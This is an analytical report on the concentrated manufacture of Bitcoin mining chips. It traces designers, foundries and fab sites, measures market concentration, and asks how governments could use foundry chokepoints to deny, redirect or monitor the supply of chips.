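# Concentrated fabrication of cryptocurrency-mining chips and the power it gives states

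## What mining chips are and how they are made

Bitcoin is a digital currency that runs without a central bank. Computers around the world keep copies of one public ledger of payments, and about every ten minutes one of them adds a new batch of payments, called a block. The people and firms who run the computers that add blocks are called miners, and they earn new bitcoins for each block they add. Miners once used home computers, but now they use machines full of application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips that can perform only one calculation. A few companies design the chips, and a few factories, mostly in East Asia, make them.

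A government with authority over those factories might be able to decide who mines Bitcoin, depending on what the chips compute, how fast they go out of date and how long a new one takes to make.

### What a miner computes

A block is a list of payments with a short header. The header contains a digital fingerprint (a hash) of the payments, the hash of the previous block, a timestamp, the current difficulty setting and the nonce, which is a number that the miner can change at will. The hashes come from SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a 256-bit number. The same input always gives the same hash, but nobody has a practical way to work back from the hash to the input. Even the smallest change to the input gives a completely different hash. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) gives an example in which the hash of "ccaf"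 begins with 50896e72 and the hash of "CCAF" begins with 17c791bb.

Under proof of work, a miner can add a block only after finding a nonce that brings the header's hash below a target. Nobody can predict the hash a nonce will produce, so miners have to try one after another. Finding a nonce that works takes an enormous number of attempts, but anyone can check it with a single quick calculation.

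Taylor (2017), a computer scientist who traced the history of mining hardware, gives the exact rule. The miner applies SHA-256 twice, and the result must be smaller than 65,535 × 2²⁰⁸ / D, where D is the difficulty. A hash can take 2²⁵⁶ values, all about equally likely, so a single try succeeds about once in D × 2³² attempts. If all miners together compute H hashes per second (the hashrate), the average wait for a block is:

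D × 2³² / H seconds

When Bitcoin started in January 2009, its difficulty D was 1. Four to eight ordinary processor cores could together compute about 7 million hashes per second, enough to find a block every ten minutes. By the end of 2024 the hashrate was close to 800 exahashes per second (EH/s), or 800 quintillion hashes per second, and a block took about 480 sextillion hashes.

The formula also shows that if miners add machines and the difficulty D stays the same, blocks come too fast. So after every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, the Bitcoin software makes a difficulty adjustment, multiplying D by the ratio of 14 days to the time those blocks took.

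Suppose that half the world's machines shut down just after an adjustment. Blocks now arrive every twenty minutes, so the next 2,016 take four weeks. Then D halves, and blocks arrive every ten minutes again. During the four slow weeks, each remaining machine earns what it earned before, because its odds per hash depend only on D. After the adjustment, it earns twice as much. When miners add machines, D rises and everyone else earns less.

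### Why efficient hardware wins

Over time, Bitcoin pays out the same number of new coins however many machines are running. Since 2024 the reward has been 3.125 bitcoins per block, or about 450 a day, plus the fees that users attach to their payments. In *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies*, Capponi, Ólafsson and Alsabah (2021) base an economic model on the facts that the total reward does not depend on the total hashrate and that each miner can expect a share of it equal to their share of the hashrate. In their model, competition leaves only the miners whose cost of computing a hash is lower than what it earns on average.

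Most of that cost is electricity. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 49 mining firms in 2024, which together ran nearly half of the world's hashrate, and found that electricity made up more than 80% of their cash operating expenses, at a median price of $45 per megawatt-hour. The most efficient fleet in the survey used 18.0 joules per terahash (J/TH), or trillion hashes, and the least efficient used 71.4. At the median price, running one petahash per second (PH/s), or a thousand terahashes per second, costs the most efficient fleet about $19 a day in electricity and the least efficient about $77. Miners call the daily revenue from one PH/s the hashprice. When the hashprice is between $19 and $77, the most efficient fleet earns more than it spends on electricity, while the least efficient loses money by running unless its power is much cheaper than the median.

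Efficient mining firms run out of cheap electricity contracts before they can take over the whole network. Capponi and colleagues argue that these capacity limits leave room for smaller and less efficient miners.

Getting the hardware early matters as well. Taylor calculated that, at the average growth in difficulty from 2009 to 2017, a machine earned almost 57% of its lifetime bitcoins in its first three months, so a miner who received a new model three months late missed more than half of its potential earnings. That effect has weakened considerably. The hashrate grew by 59% over 2024, or under 2% per fortnight, compared with the 13.7% fortnightly growth in difficulty that Taylor used. A late delivery still costs a miner money, but it is no longer likely to ruin the investment by itself.

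### From home computers to 3 nm chips

The first miners used the central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer. By October 2010 they had moved to graphics processing units (GPUs), whose many small cores can try many nonces at once. Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer can rearrange, followed in 2011. Companies announced the first mining ASICs in 2012 and delivered them in 2013, and soon nobody could mine profitably with anything else.

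An ASIC mines more efficiently than other chips because its designer leaves out everything that SHA-256 does not need. The figures below show how much energy this saves. The last row is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's average for working fleets, and the others are calculated from speeds and power ratings in Taylor.

| Hardware | Type in use from | Energy per terahash |
|---|---|---|
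| GPU (AMD 7970) | October 2010 | about 300,000 J |
| FPGA (four-chip board) | June 2011 | about 45,000 J |
| 130 nm ASIC (ASICMiner) | early 2013 | about 7,600 J |
| 55 nm ASIC (BitFury) | mid-2013 | about 800 J |
| 16 nm ASIC (Bitmain Antminer S9) | mid-2015 | about 98 J |
| Average working fleet | June 2024 | 28.2 J |

A miner who went back to that graphics card today would use about ten thousand times as much electricity per hash as the average competitor. This is basic to assessing state power because a miner who cannot get ASICs cannot fall back on ordinary computers.

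The nanometre figures stand for process nodes, the generations of chipmaking technology. Smaller transistors switch with less energy, so miners have sought chips made on each new node. The first ASICs used a 130 nm process. Designers reached 28 nm before the end of 2013 and 16 nm by mid-2015. In April 2020 the trade outlet CoinDesk (2020) reported 7 nm chips in the latest machines and predicted that miners would soon stop competing mainly on hardware. That prediction was premature, since by 2024 the most advanced mining chips used a 3 nm process, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that the fleets in its survey had become 24% more efficient in a single year. Its researchers think progress has slowed since the early years, but they see a revival from 2023 onwards.

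A chip's efficiency depends on its circuit design as well as its node. BitFury's 55 nm chip of 2013 used about 0.8 watts per gigahash per second, while the 28 nm machines of two American rivals, HashFast and CoinTerra, used more than 1.1. BitFury had the better circuit design and a head start of several months, and both rivals went out of business. A good designer limited to an older factory can therefore sometimes beat a weaker designer with a newer one, but it is not safe to assume that this holds across a gap as wide as that between 28 nm and 3 nm.

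### From design to running machine

Taylor gives unusually exact dates for one early chip, the 130 nm ASIC from the Shenzhen start-up ASICMiner. Three founders set up ASICMiner in early July 2012.

**Design.** Production starts with a fabless designer, a company that designs chips but owns no factory. A mining chip is simple by industry standards because engineers can draw one hashing circuit and repeat it across the silicon, though they still have to place every component and route the wires between them. ASICMiner had a first layout by early August and final specifications by 22 September, so design took under three months.

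**Tape-out.** The designer then sends the final design to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. The design determines the masks, the patterned plates used to print each layer of the chip. Masks are a large one-off expense. Butterfly Labs, an American competitor that used a 65 nm process, paid about $500,000 for them. A mistake in the masks can mean paying for new ones and waiting again.

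**Wafer fabrication.** The foundry builds up the circuits layer by layer on discs of silicon in its factory, or fab. Only a few companies in the world can perform this stage at the newest nodes.

**Packaging and testing.** The foundry or a specialist packaging firm cuts the wafer into individual chips, seals each one in a case with electrical contacts and removes the defective ones. According to the Bitcoin Wiki's *List of Bitcoin mining ASICs*, the first mining ASIC on the market was a 110 nm chip that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC made for the Avalon project. It was about 4 mm square and came in a 7 mm package. ASICMiner showed photographs of its packaged chip on 28 December, so mask-making, fabrication and packaging took about fourteen weeks in total.

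**Assembly.** The company that makes the mining machine is usually the one that designed the chip. It or its contractor mounts the chips on circuit boards and adds a power supply, cooling and control software. Bitmain's Antminer S9 held 189 chips in a shoebox-sized case. ASICMiner had its boards, each with 64 chips, by 31 January 2013, about five weeks after the photographs.

**Shipping and installation.** Freight companies carry the machines to the mining firm, which needs a building, cooling and a lot of electricity ready. ASICMiner skipped the shipping because it ran the machines itself, and had them mining by 14 February.

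That makes about five months from final specifications to running machines, and a little over seven from the company's founding. Newer processes print many more layers, so the fourteen weeks of foundry work and packaging are probably a minimum for a 3 nm chip. But an experienced designer starts from last year's chip and may save design time.

Mining machines can also arrive late. Butterfly Labs took its first orders in June 2012 and promised delivery that November, but its chip drew four to eight times more power than expected, and the company had to redesign every machine. The foundry and the packaging firm also had delays, and Butterfly Labs needed nearly a year to clear the backlog. Buyers have faced waits more recently too. Capponi and colleagues describe how Bitmain, facing more demand than it could meet, doubled its prices and sold machines months before it expected to ship them. In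 the 2024 Cambridge survey, 45% of miners rated logistical problems, such as supply bottlenecks and late deliveries, as a serious constraint on their growth, and 47% said the same of finding somewhere to plug the machines in.

### What a state could do at a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a stage of supply that few actors control and that others cannot soon replace. A government with authority over one could deny chips to some or all buyers, redirect them to buyers it prefers (including itself), or leave the trade alone and use its position to learn who is buying.

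The last of these matters more than it sounds, because miners are hard to find. Most work through pools, services that combine the hashing of many miners and share out the rewards, and an outsider can locate only the pool's servers. Sales records would fill some of that gap. The foundry has a record of how many wafers each designer ordered, and the machine maker has a record of who bought the machines, although the machine maker's record goes out of date when buyers resell them.

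Farrell and Newman's theory of this kind of power, in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), is that global economic networks tend to grow a few heavily connected hubs, and that states with authority over the hubs can use them against other states. They call the power to cut others off from a hub or penalise their use of it the chokepoint effect, which corresponds to denial. They call the power to collect the information that passes through a hub the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone else.

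Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send each other payment instructions. A group of European and American banks built it in the 1970s because they feared depending on a single New York bank's rival system. By 2016, about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries relied on it, and the United States and its allies could use it to watch payments and shut countries out. Mining chips have a similarly ironic history, since ASICMiner's founders wanted to keep Butterfly Labs from becoming the only supplier.

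On this account, a state can exploit a hub only if it has legal or physical jurisdiction over it and domestic laws and agencies fit for the purpose. For the internet, Farrell and Newman judge that Washington could oblige American companies to hand over data but had no institutions for cutting other countries off, so it had the panopticon without the chokepoint. Where the hubs lie in several countries, those governments have to act together. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines what the state gains as "a bargaining advantage over others in a contained system". This definition is useful because a threat to cut supply can bring such an advantage before anyone carries it out.

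Farrell and Newman's theory fits chips only partly. They tested it on bank messages and internet traffic, mention supply chains only in passing, and exclude ordinary commodities with many suppliers. Some of the forces that create their hubs are clearly at work in chipmaking, above all economies of scale and learning by doing. Network effects are not, because a bank gains when other banks join SWIFT, whereas a miner loses when others buy the same machine and the mining difficulty rises. A leading foundry is protected because it is hard to copy, but that can change if somebody spends enough money. The older liberal view, which Farrell and Newman attribute to Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, is that such unequal positions tend to even out over time and that dependence usually runs both ways. Which view better describes mining chips depends on how long it would take to develop a substitute.

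The theory also does not treat redirection, in which a government uses what it withholds from others, as a separate category. A government that holds back a shipment of mining chips can run them itself, but it cannot use a bank's messages as its own by blocking them.

### The questions to answer, in order

The order of the questions matters because each answer limits the next. For example, if another fab could take over within six months, even the strictest ban on production would be effective for only about six months.

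1. Who designs the chips, who fabricates them, and which governments have jurisdiction over each company and factory?
2. If one fab stopped, could another make the same chips, how soon, and how much efficiency would they lose?
3. What legal means does a government have to restrict what a foundry makes and for whom? Could it take over the fab, or only its output?
4. What can a government still do about a machine after it has left the factory?
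5. If production halted, what would happen to the hashrate, given that the machines already in place keep running?
6. If a state diverted the new chips to itself, could it gather more than half of the hashrate and so reorder or exclude payments?
7. What happened in real cases that come close to each of these situations, and do the estimates survive the comparison?
8. Which of the answers also hold for AI chips?

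## Tracing who designs and fabricates the chips, and where

Bitmain, the largest designer of mining chips, has its headquarters in Beijing, but the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes its chips. The Chinese government can give orders to Bitmain's managers but does not control TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. People who assume a chip is made in its designer's home country, a common error, will credit the wrong government with the power to stop production.

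Tracing who designs and fabricates mining chips, and where, requires separate lists of designers, foundries and fab sites, linked chip by chip. Sites need their own list because a foundry can have fabs in more than one country. TSMC runs fabs in Taiwan, mainland China, Japan and the United States, and Samsung makes chips for other companies in South Korea and Texas.

Canaan, the third-largest designer, is spread across several countries. According to its *Form 20-F* for 2025, an annual report to US regulators, the parent is a Cayman Islands company with its head office in Singapore and its shares listed on Nasdaq in New York. It does much of its business through Chinese subsidiaries, buys wafers from two outside foundries, and assembles machines in China, Southeast Asia and the United States. An analyst could not tell from these locations alone which government has authority over the fab.

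### The designers

The best recent figures on designers come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey of mining firms. In June 2024, Bitmain had 82.0% of the market, MicroBT 15.0%, Canaan 2.1% and all other makers combined 0.9%. These shares are based on answers from 46 firms, weighted by hashrate. They describe the machines miners had in mid-2024 rather than what designers sold that year.

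The United States accounted for 75.4% of the mining activity that firms in the sample reported. The Cambridge researchers warn that this probably overstates the US share and mention another estimate of 36%. They collected no hashrate data from China. That gap probably makes Canaan look smaller than it is, since customers in China provided about 66% of its revenue from mining machines in 2023 and 41% in 2025. Some of those customers may have run their machines abroad, so the size of the error is hard to judge.

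An older estimate also gives Bitmain most of the world market for mining hardware. Caixin Global's *Top Crypto Mining-Equipment Maker Gears Up for IPO* (2018) puts its share at 74.5%, a figure from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan that Bitmain cited in the draft prospectus for a planned share listing in Hong Kong. A company seeking investors has reason to choose a flattering estimate, but this one is still lower than the Cambridge figure.

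Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of the market shares in percent. One company with the whole market gives 10,000, and a hundred equal companies give 100. The Cambridge shares give:

82.0² + 15.0² + 2.1² = 6,724 + 225 + 4 = 6,953

The remaining 0.9% adds less than one point, so the index is about 6,950. That is nearly four times the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 merger guidelines of the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission.

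Bias in the survey would have to be enormous to account for this. Bitmain's share alone puts the index above 1,800 unless that share is below 42.4%. The surveyed firms ran about 48% of the network's hashrate, so if Bitmain had 82% of that part, it had about 39% of the whole network from those firms alone. For its overall share to stay below 42.4%, its share among miners outside the survey would have to be less than 6%. The conclusion that the market is highly concentrated therefore doesn't depend on the exact figure of 82%.

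Canaan says most of its leading competitors are in China, which gives the Chinese government authority over most of the design stage. The government has already used some of that authority in a February 2026 circular that bans makers of mining machines from selling them within China, although Canaan continues to sell abroad. An order to stop exporting would be a far larger step, but it would hurt foreign miners only until they had another designer with access to a good foundry.

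The Herfindahl index is less helpful for measuring dependence on foundries. Regulators use it to judge whether companies could raise prices, but a designer without a fab can sell only as many chips as a foundry agrees to make. A market with ten designers of equal size would look competitive even if all ten depended on the same factory.

### What company filings reveal about foundries

Company filings are a good first source on foundries because a listed company can be penalized for misleading investors. In 2023, wafers from one major foundry made up 55.2% of Canaan's total procurement. The share was 64.0% in 2024, again from one foundry, and 57.8% in 2025, from two.

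These percentages are shares of everything Canaan bought, including circuit boards and fans, not just wafers. Although the 2024 figure was 64.0%, one foundry may well have made nearly all of Canaan's chips that year.

Canaan's second foundry in 2025 may not be a backup for the first. The company has historically used a single foundry for each generation of chips, and it warns that the failure of one foundry could affect a whole generation. If it kept to that practice in 2025, its two foundries were making different chips, and neither could simply take over the other's orders.

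Canaan says it usually signs a three-year framework agreement with a foundry and then places individual orders, paying at least half the price of each in advance. The wafers arrive four to six months after the order, compared with about fourteen weeks for ASICMiner's first chip. At the end of 2025 Canaan had $27.8 million in prepayments with its foundries, and it warns that it might not recover prepayments promptly if a supplier failed to deliver. A government that blocked an order halfway through could therefore tie up a designer's prepayment as well as its chips.

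The main document for Bitmain is still its 2018 prospectus. In *Bitmain's Prospectus Reveals a Lot About Bitcoin's Wild Ride*, Culpan (2018) reports that TSMC made Bitmain's custom mining chips and that TSMC's name appears 33 times in the prospectus's 438 pages. This is solid evidence of where Bitmain bought its chips in 2018, but the listing application lapsed the following year, and the prospectus cannot show what Bitmain buys now.

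Bitdeer, a Singapore mining company that has begun designing its own chips, is easier to trace. In the risk warnings of its annual report for 2025, Bitdeer says that it relies on a single outside foundry, which its other disclosures identify as TSMC. The Energy Mag's *Bitdeer Targets 40 EH/s in 2025, Pays $240M to TSMC for SEALMINER* (2025) lists two payments from the last quarter of 2024: $190.6 million to TSMC for a chip called SEAL02, and $52.8 million for the tape-out of its successor, SEAL03. The second payment is roughly a hundred times what Butterfly Labs paid for its masks, but it also covers risk wafers, which a foundry starts before the designer has fully proved the design.

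### Matching each chip to a foundry

A filing may show that a designer depends on a foundry without showing which chip the foundry made. The surest way to find out is to open the machine and examine the chip. TechInsights, a firm that takes electronics apart to study how they were made, did this with MicroBT's KF1978E chip from the Whatsminer M56S++. According to its *MicroBT KF1978E Whatsminer M56S++ Samsung SF3E Process Flow Analysis*, Samsung made the chip on SF3E, an early version of its 3 nm process. The chip was the first product known to be on sale with gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate, the part that switches the current, surrounds the channel on every side.

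John Wang, an analyst at the trade publication DIGITIMES, gave one reason why such an advanced process went first into a mining machine. Samsung's yield, the share of working chips on each wafer, was still low, and the company needed as many customers as it could get to help improve it. A mining chip suits that purpose because it is small and repeats one simple circuit, so a defect wastes little silicon. Designers therefore have some bargaining power with a foundry that is trying to catch up, but much less with one whose capacity is full. Canaan worries that foundries will favour larger or richer customers, and the blogger nicosmid, in *the next squeeze in bitcoin mining*, makes the same point about buyers with long-standing commitments at TSMC.

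Evidence for other chips is weaker. D-Central, which sells mining equipment, says in its *bitcoin asic chip evolution guide* that Bitmain's chips moved from TSMC's 28 nm process in 2015 to a 5 nm process in recent models. nicosmid also says that the Antminer S21 series uses TSMC's 5 nm process. In another article, D-Central says that Samsung made the chips for MicroBT's M30S on its 8 nm process. These claims may be right, but the sources are less authoritative than a company filing or a laboratory, and two blogs that agree may have copied the same claim.

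Reports about the next generation of chips are second-hand too. Garreffa (2025), writing for the technology site TweakTown, relays a report in the Korean newspaper Hankyung that Samsung will make new chips for MicroBT and Canaan on its 2 nm process. He adds that Bitmain's new chips will use TSMC's 2 nm process. Because Garreffa is summarizing the Hankyung story, the two articles count as one piece of evidence.

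These accounts conflict. nicosmid presents mining mainly as an industry exposed to TSMC, whereas D-Central describes TSMC and Samsung as two partners advancing in parallel. Garreffa's article describes Canaan as a Samsung customer, but TSMC made the chip for the original Avalon miner, the forerunner of Canaan's current machines. Specifying the chip and date for each claim resolves part of the conflict, because a designer can change foundries between generations. For example, Canaan may have used Samsung for its 2 nm chip but not for its older ones.

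The fab locations in the table are inferred from where each foundry ran the process at the time, except where the entry is "not known".

| Designer | Chip or machine | Node | Foundry | Fab location | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitmain | BM1385 (Antminer S7, 2015) | 28 nm | TSMC | Taiwan | Fair: Culpan confirms the foundry as of 2018, but only D-Central gives the chip and node |
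| Bitmain | BM1370 (Antminer S21 Pro, 2024) | 5 nm | TSMC | Probably Taiwan | Weak: D-Central and nicosmid agree |
| Bitmain | Next generation | 2 nm | TSMC | Probably Taiwan | Weak: press report by Garreffa |
| MicroBT | Whatsminer M30S | 8 nm | Samsung | South Korea | Weak: D-Central only |
| MicroBT | KF1978E (Whatsminer M56S++) | 3 nm | Samsung | South Korea | Strong on node and foundry: TechInsights examined the chip |
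| MicroBT and Canaan | Next generation | 2 nm | Samsung | South Korea or Texas | Weak: Garreffa, second-hand |
| Canaan | Chips bought in 2025 | Not known | Two foundries, names not known | Not known | Strong on the number of foundries: Canaan |
| Bitdeer | SEAL02 | Not known | TSMC | Not known | Strong on the foundry: payments in The Energy Mag |
| Bitdeer | SEAL03 | Not known | TSMC | Not known | Strong on the foundry: company announcement |

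Bitdeer (2025), the March 2025 announcement in the last row, reported successful tests of SEAL03. It named TSMC as the company's partner and described the fabrication process only as one of the most advanced.

### Does TSMC make nearly all of them?

Foundries other than TSMC have made mining chips, despite the common claim that TSMC makes them all. TechInsights found Samsung's process in a MicroBT chip, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, made a 7 nm chip for the small designer MinerVa. nicosmid puts TSMC's share of the world foundry market at roughly 70% in 2025, but that market covers chips of every kind, so the figure doesn't measure TSMC's share of mining chips.

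A more careful claim is that TSMC and Samsung together make over 95% of mining chips. The Cambridge shares allow a rough test. If TSMC made the chips in all of Bitmain's machines and Samsung made those in all of MicroBT's, TSMC would account for at least 82% of the hashrate and Samsung for at least 15%, which is 97% before counting Canaan and other designers. Even if none of these smaller designers used TSMC or Samsung, the combined share would fall below 95% only if other foundries made the chips in Bitmain and MicroBT machines that account for more than two percentage points of the hashrate.

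The claim is plausible, but it depends on an assumption that nobody has proved for every model, and on a survey that included no miners in China. It also describes the machines running in mid-2024, not the chips that foundries are making now. If the Samsung orders in Garreffa's article are real and large, Samsung's share of new chips could be well above 15% while its share of running machines hardly changes for a year or more.

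For a government, the split between the two foundries matters more than their combined share. If the rough split is right, Taiwan has authority over the foundry that makes the chips for about four-fifths of the hashrate, and South Korea has authority over the one that makes the chips for most of the rest. South Korea could stop Samsung from supplying MicroBT, but that alone would not affect Bitmain. A complete halt would require both governments, or a third government with power over something both foundries use.

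### The fab sites

The foundry and the process node together narrow the list of fabs that could have made a chip. TSMC's 28 nm production was in Taiwan when Bitmain launched the Antminer S7 in 2015, which suggests that the S7's chips were made there. Samsung started its 3 nm production in South Korea, so the KF1978E almost certainly comes from there. These inferences are weaker evidence than a document that names the factory, but much more reliable than guessing from the designer's address.

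It is harder to determine whether American fabs make mining chips. Samsung's older site in Austin, Texas, makes chips at 14 nm and above, so it cannot be the source of the 8 nm and 3 nm chips in the table. Samsung planned its newer site in Taylor, Texas, for 2 nm production, so that site could in principle fill the orders from MicroBT and Canaan. TSMC's first fab in Arizona makes 4 nm chips on a refinement of the 5 nm process, so it could in principle make a version of Bitmain's recent chips. A suitable process does not prove that either site makes mining chips, so an analyst should mark the entries for Taylor and Arizona as unknown until better evidence is available.

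Announcements about American-made mining machines do not show where the chips were fabricated. Canaan added production in the United States in early 2025, but that work consists of assembling machines from existing chips. Better evidence would be a supply contract that names the fab, or the "country of diffusion" that chip companies record, meaning the country where a fab processed the wafer.

The location where TSMC makes Bitmain's chips affects which governments have direct authority over production. If TSMC made them in Arizona, the US government would have direct authority over the factory and its staff, even though the owner is Taiwanese and the customer Chinese. Taiwan would keep its authority over the parent company. When TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, the US government has to act through Taiwan's government or use its own power over the technology that TSMC uses.

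### New designers

The Cambridge researchers name Bitdeer, Auradine and Proto as newcomers that are winning advance orders or support from established mining firms. They say a newcomer needs a lot of money, deep technical skill and access to a foundry. Investors can provide the money and new staff can provide the skill, but access depends on a foundry agreeing to allocate capacity.

Bitdeer has disclosed the most publicly. Bitdeer (2026) reports that its own mining reached 55.2 EH/s as it installed more of its SEALMINER machines. That is about 7% of the network's hashrate at the end of 2024, but the network has grown since, and Bitdeer may not have made all of the machines it uses. The company is preparing two versions of its next chip, SEAL04, in case one fails. The first version used 6 to 7 J/TH in tests, but this was for the chip alone in its most energy-efficient mode, so a complete machine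 would use more. Bitdeer aimed to start mass production in early 2026.

A successful newcomer does not necessarily make the supply of chips safer. If Bitdeer took ten percentage points of the market from Bitmain, the Herfindahl index for designers would drop from about 6,950 to about 5,510. But TSMC's share would not change if it makes the chips for both companies. If MicroBT took the same ten points instead, the index would drop less, to about 5,810, but Samsung's share would rise from 15% to 25%, and a stoppage at TSMC would do less damage to future supply.

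Auradine and Proto are American. Auradine is a Californian start-up backed by the mining firm MARA, and Proto is the mining business of the payments company Block. Having American designers gives the US government authority over more of the design stage and gives buyers who distrust Chinese suppliers an alternative, but it does not by itself move any fabrication to the United States. Each of their chips needs its own line in the table, with evidence for the foundry and the site, just as a Bitmain chip does.

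Unlike the other entrants, Intel owned fabs. It announced a mining chip in early 2022, with Block among the first customers, and launched it that April as Blockscale. In April 2023, it said it was ending the product line to focus its spending on its wider manufacturing strategy. An analyst would still have to check where the wafers came from, because Intel also buys some of its chips from TSMC. But if a shortage had made Blockscale valuable enough, Intel could have tried to move production into its own factories, an option that Bitmain, MicroBT, Canaan and Bitdeer don't have.

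## Testing whether other fabs could replace a lost one

Bitmain, MicroBT, Canaan and Bitdeer own no fabs, so a designer that lost its foundry would have to find another willing to make its chips. A government that can cut designers off from a foundry has more power over them the longer the move takes and the worse the replacement chips are.

### Moving a design to another foundry

If a foundry loses one fab but runs the same process at another, it can usually move the order there with few changes to the chip's design. Losing the whole foundry is much harder to work around, because each foundry has its own library of ready-made circuit blocks and its own process design kit, a set of rules and models for what its equipment can print and how its transistors behave. A designer who changes foundries has to lay out the chip again under different rules.

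nicosmid estimates that moving a chip from TSMC's 5 nm process to Samsung's equivalent typically takes 12 to 18 months, and sometimes longer. This is a consultant's figure, without a breakdown, so it is better to treat it as a rough guide.

The designer would then need a new tape-out, which Canaan describes as very costly. Bitdeer paid $52.8 million for its SEAL03 tape-out and some early wafers, so the tape-out itself cost at most that much. Canaan's entire research and development budget in 2025 was $63.1 million, and it lost $210.3 million that year. A designer of Canaan's size could probably afford one unplanned tape-out, but would have difficulty paying for a second if the first failed.

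Yield is still a problem after a successful tape-out. It depends on both the chip's design and the foundry's process, so experience at the old foundry only partly carries over. The designer and the new foundry have to find which parts of the chip fail and correct them over several batches.

The new foundry also needs free capacity. Canaan warns that a foundry it has not used before might charge more, deliver poor quality or allocate too few wafers. Since Canaan's wafers arrive four to six months after an order, a forced move would take roughly 16 to 24 months from the decision to the first large delivery. The move could take a few months less if nicosmid's estimate already includes the first production wafers.

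Designers can avoid most of this delay by preparing early. Apple had both TSMC and Samsung make its A9 phone chip in 2015, which meant paying for a version of the design for each company's process. Designers of mining chips have changed foundries too, but apparently between generations, when they needed a new design anyway. In 2020 the news site Forkast reported research by Elwood Asset Management that listed Canaan as a TSMC customer, whereas nicosmid now lists it as a Samsung customer. A government that announces a ban a year in advance gives designers time to prepare a design for another foundry.

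### How many wafers mining needs

A foundry's willingness to take on mining chips, or to drop them, depends partly on how much of its capacity they use. The number of wafers is:

wafers per year = new hashrate / (hashrate per chip × good chips per wafer)

Suppose miners add 300 EH/s in a year, each chip computes 0.6 TH/s and each wafer contains 2,000 good chips. One wafer then provides 1,200 TH/s, so 300 EH/s requires 250,000 wafers. TSMC's 2025 output was equivalent to 15.02 million standard 300 mm wafers, so mining would need about 1.7% of it.

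Published figures can replace most of these assumptions. TheEnergyMag's *From Exahash to Gigawatt* puts the network's average hashrate at 778 EH/s in December 2024 and 1,048 EH/s a year later, a rise of 270 EH/s. SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* describes the 19.3 mm² chip that SMIC makes for MinerVa. A machine with 360 of these chips draws 3,300 watts.

About 3,500 chips of that size fit on a 300 mm wafer. In a simple yield model, the share of chips without a defect is e^(−A × D), where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. Even at one defect per square centimetre, which would be a lot for a mature process, 82% of these chips would have no defects, or about 2,900 per wafer.

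SemiAnalysis doesn't give the machine's hashrate. According to nicosmid, 7 nm machines use 30 J/TH or more, so at 3,300 watts the machine would reach at most 110 TH/s, or 0.31 TH/s per chip.

| Case | New hashrate | TH/s per chip | Good chips per wafer | Wafers per year | Share of TSMC's 2025 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | 300 EH/s | 0.6 | 2,000 | 250,000 | 1.7% |
| MinerVa chip, net growth in 2025 | 270 EH/s | 0.31 | 2,900 | about 300,000 | 2.0% |
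| The same, if miners also replaced a quarter of their old hashrate | 465 EH/s | 0.31 | 2,900 | about 520,000 | 3.5% |

The last row allows for new machines that replace old ones, which net growth leaves out. The one-quarter figure is an assumption, but some allowance is necessary. In 2026, net growth would be useless as a measure of production. VanEck's *Mid-May 2026 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2026) found the hashrate 13.2% below its peak of the previous November, but miners still buy some machines when the network is shrinking.

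Most chips sold in 2025 came from newer processes than MinerVa's and may do more hashing per wafer, which would lower the estimate. But TSMC's total includes wafers from old processes that no miner would use. If only a quarter of its wafers came from suitable lines, mining chips would take up 8% of that capacity, rather than 2.0% of the total. Samsung also makes some of the chips, so mining uses a smaller share of TSMC's capacity than these figures suggest.

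Elwood estimated that mining brought TSMC $350 million to $400 million in one quarter of 2020 and called this 5% of its sales. TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of that year was about $10 billion, so the share was closer to 4%. By 2025, its average quarterly revenue had grown to more than $30 billion, and the same amount from mining would be only a little over 1% of that.

TSMC could therefore drop every mining customer and lose little money, especially if other customers were waiting for the wafers. A government would meet much less resistance asking for this than asking TSMC to drop Apple or Nvidia. Losing mining customers would hurt a foundry with idle equipment more, and such a foundry would also be the most likely to take on a designer that TSMC had turned away.

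### The 2021 shortage and the competition with AI

The 2021 chip shortage is the closest thing to a real test of how fast supply can respond. nicosmid reports that new mining machines launched at about $30 per TH/s and rose within months to $80 to $100 or more. Delivery times went from weeks to six months or longer. Miners who had ordered in advance still got their machines, while the others had to pay the higher prices or wait.

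Buyers were willing to pay this much because mining was so profitable. The hashprice that year ranged from about $200 to $400 per PH/s per day (nicosmid's newsletter gives the unit as TH, evidently by mistake). At $300, a machine bought for $90 per TH/s earned back its price in 300 days, before electricity. Buyers were paying three times the launch price, so designers had a strong reason to find extra foundry capacity, yet the bottleneck lasted several quarters. That fits the estimate that changing foundries takes more than a year. But the shortage affected the whole industry at once, so a designer cut off by one foundry in a quieter year might find another more easily.

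According to nicosmid, TSMC's 3 nm lines are under heavy pressure from Apple, Nvidia and other large customers, which reserve wafers years ahead. Mining companies had already lost out to AI companies in the competition for electricity, and their suppliers now compete with AI chip designers for wafers. Auradine, one of the American newcomers to mining chips, has renamed itself Velaura and shifted its main business to AI chips. nicosmid thinks conditions in mining almost certainly influenced the change as much as conditions in AI did. A company with an AI product is also a more attractive customer for TSMC.

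However, demand for mining machines was weak in 2025 and 2026, unlike in 2021. TheEnergyMag reports that buyers had more bargaining power than sellers in 2025 and that even Bitmain was cutting prices by the end of the year. Canaan's inventories, which include parts and raw materials as well as finished machines, grew from $94.6 million to $180.8 million that year. If a government stopped production in such a market, miners would feel little effect until stocks ran down.

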